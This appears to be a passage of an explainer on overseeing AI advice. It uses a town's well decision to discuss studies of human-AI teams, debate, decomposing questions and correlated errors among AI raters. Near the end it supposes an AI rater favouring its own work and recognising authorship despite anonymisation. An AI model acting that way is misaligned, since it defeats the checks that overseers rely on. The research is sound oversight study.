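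In a later round, after the workers had gained practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them all the AI's work, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy. Specialists may also gain little from such help in their own field, but a toxicologist judging a filter is a beginner and might gain more.

Later studies found little or no benefit from dividing the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long documents and detection of deception. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. On a selection of the questions where the AI was least confident, it was still right more often than people were (37.7% against 28.4%), so there was little to gain from giving those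 questions to people.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time. In practice, even the best rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset and method was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers at random, it was more confident in the right one only 73% of the time, against 50% by chance.

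Shi and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance. One showed people three possible answers with reasons, and the other divided the question into subtasks and filled in the ones the AI was confident about. The table shows how people's accuracy changed.

| Assistance | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
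| Subtasks | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes and recognised fewer dangerous plans. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. The study's records don't show whether people were randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

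The people in these three studies were online workers, not specialists in the subjects they judged. Dividing the work requires a person who does better than the AI on difficult questions, and an engineer should do so on filter questions more often than the online workers did in the studies. The town could check by giving its engineer and the AI rater the same test questions.

Some criteria may need a person to judge them, however confident the AI is. In an online discussion of the DeepMind work, a critic argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would decide, so the committee would not have to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were right, and that people's values change. For example, an AI might correctly guess how large a safety margin the town wants for infants, but only the residents can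 confirm it.

### Arguments for both sides

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The first study by Recchia and colleagues included a simple version in which people read one argument for each answer. These people were more accurate than the others when the AI's own answer was wrong, but their overall advantage was not statistically significant. In the DeepMind experiments, showing people a case for "accurate" and a case for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. Shi and colleagues report that an AI critic that pointed out faults in answers helped individual people, but a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

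According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research shows that debate helps only when the debaters know things the judge doesn't. A toxicologist judging a filter is in that position, so debate may suit a mixed panel. But Recchia and colleagues point out that earlier successes came from comparing debate with an adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always follows such an adviser will be right only 50% of the time. It is much harder to improve on an adviser that gives its own best answer and is right 75% of the time.

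Debate might also bring up problems that nobody on the panel had thought of. An AI arguing against reopening the well has a reason to look for conditions in which the filter would fail, and may find the drought. The toxicologist would then know about the objection but still have to decide whether it was correct. To test whether debate helps with that decision, researchers could show the same debates to a toxicologist, a hydrogeologist and an engineer and compare how well each judged claims outside their own field. The experiments described here don't test this, because their judges were not specialists.

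### Breaking the question into smaller pieces

If nobody can judge all of the advice, perhaps people can judge small parts of it. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide questions into subtasks, answer the ones it was confident about and pass the others to people. The AI then combined the results into a final answer. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for fact-finding, 25 for reading comprehension and 18 for very difficult exam questions. It made no difference to detecting deception. The researchers think this was because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Similarly, if the AI divided the advice into groundwater, filter and dose, the subtasks could leave out the drought claim.

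Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this approach has two deeper problems. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of AI is safe. People would have to judge that research, and might do so by dividing it into smaller questions.

Some of the smaller questions would still require judgment, perhaps including how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. The engineer may likewise have to decide how far a filter test on another town's water applies to this well, and two good engineers could disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Dividing the question is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true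 in AI safety research.

The other problem is how to combine the answers when each is uncertain and the uncertainties are connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI is safe. The remaining risk is low if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same false assumption, they could all be wrong. Debate and similar methods usually combine answers as steps in a logical argument, which doesn't account for such connections.

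In the well example, suppose the town also dilutes the filtered water with river water, so that the water is unsafe only if both the filter and the dilution fail. The engineer correctly estimates that the filter is inadequate in one year out of ten, and the hydrogeologist correctly estimates that the river is too low for dilution in one year out of ten. If the two failures were independent, both would happen in one year out of 100. But if drought causes both, they happen in the same years, and the water is unsafe in one year out of ten. If the town assumed the failures were independent, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, even though neither specialist had made a mistake.

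Asking both specialists when their part would fail should reveal the drought here. Other connections are harder to find, and Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of findings can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. They suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Someone still has to build the network, and for the well that person would have to understand both filters and rivers.

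Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. They propose testing it by giving non-experts connected questions that experts can already answer and measuring how much different methods help.

### Do several AI raters count as several specialists?

The town could also replace the whole panel with AI raters, one for each field. If these raters made the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the advice, their approval would be little evidence that the advice was sound. Shi and colleagues measured how far errors overlap, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce and 1 means two raters get exactly the same questions wrong. The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

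These correlations make a large difference to how many mistakes a rater catches. Suppose the author of the advice and the rater are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no claims. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the rater misses one of the author's mistakes is

0.1 + 0.9ρ.

A rater that is right 90% of the time would miss 10% of the author's mistakes if its errors were independent of the author's. It would miss 47% if the correlation between their errors were 0.41, and 64% if it were 0.60. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that a rater will catch most of the author's mistakes.

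Adding more AI raters would not help much. By the formula for experts with correlated errors, raters with a correlation of 0.60 are worth at most 1.7 independent ones, no matter how many there are. This is close to the earlier finding that judges from seven model families were worth about 1.9 independent judges.

These estimates are rough. Shi and colleagues combined easy and difficult questions, which raises both correlations because everyone tends to get the difficult ones wrong. They also compared only two models, and the people they tested were not specialists. The correlation between an engineer's errors about filters and a model's may be much lower than 0.41, so the engineer could help the panel more than these figures suggest.

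Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be correlated because models can share training data, training methods and even the same reward model, whose mistakes they would all inherit. When a single model plays the hydrogeologist, the toxicologist and the engineer in turn, only the instructions differ. Different instructions may still reduce oversights, since a model told to act as a hydrogeologist may be more likely to consider drought. They are less likely to correct factual errors. If the model has learned the wrong figure for how much pollutant carbon can hold, it will probably use that figure in all three roles.

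AI raters may also fall short of a specialist's standard. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees. These tests measured how well models do the work, not how well they grade it, but they suggest that a high benchmark score is a poor reason to replace a specialist with a model.

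An AI rater might also favour its own work. If the town's engineer corrected the AI's advice and the same AI then compared the two versions, it might choose the one it wrote.

Using a different model as the rater would stop the rater from directly favouring its own work, but this may not be enough, because the 0.60 overlap was between models from two different companies. Removing the author's name may not be enough either, because models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

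Before relying on its AI raters, the town could give them the same test questions as its specialists, including some about filters that failed in a drought, and record which of them caught each mistake. An AI rater that caught mistakes the engineer missed would be useful on the panel even if it was less accurate overall. If the three AI raters all missed the same mistakes, the town should count them as one rater.
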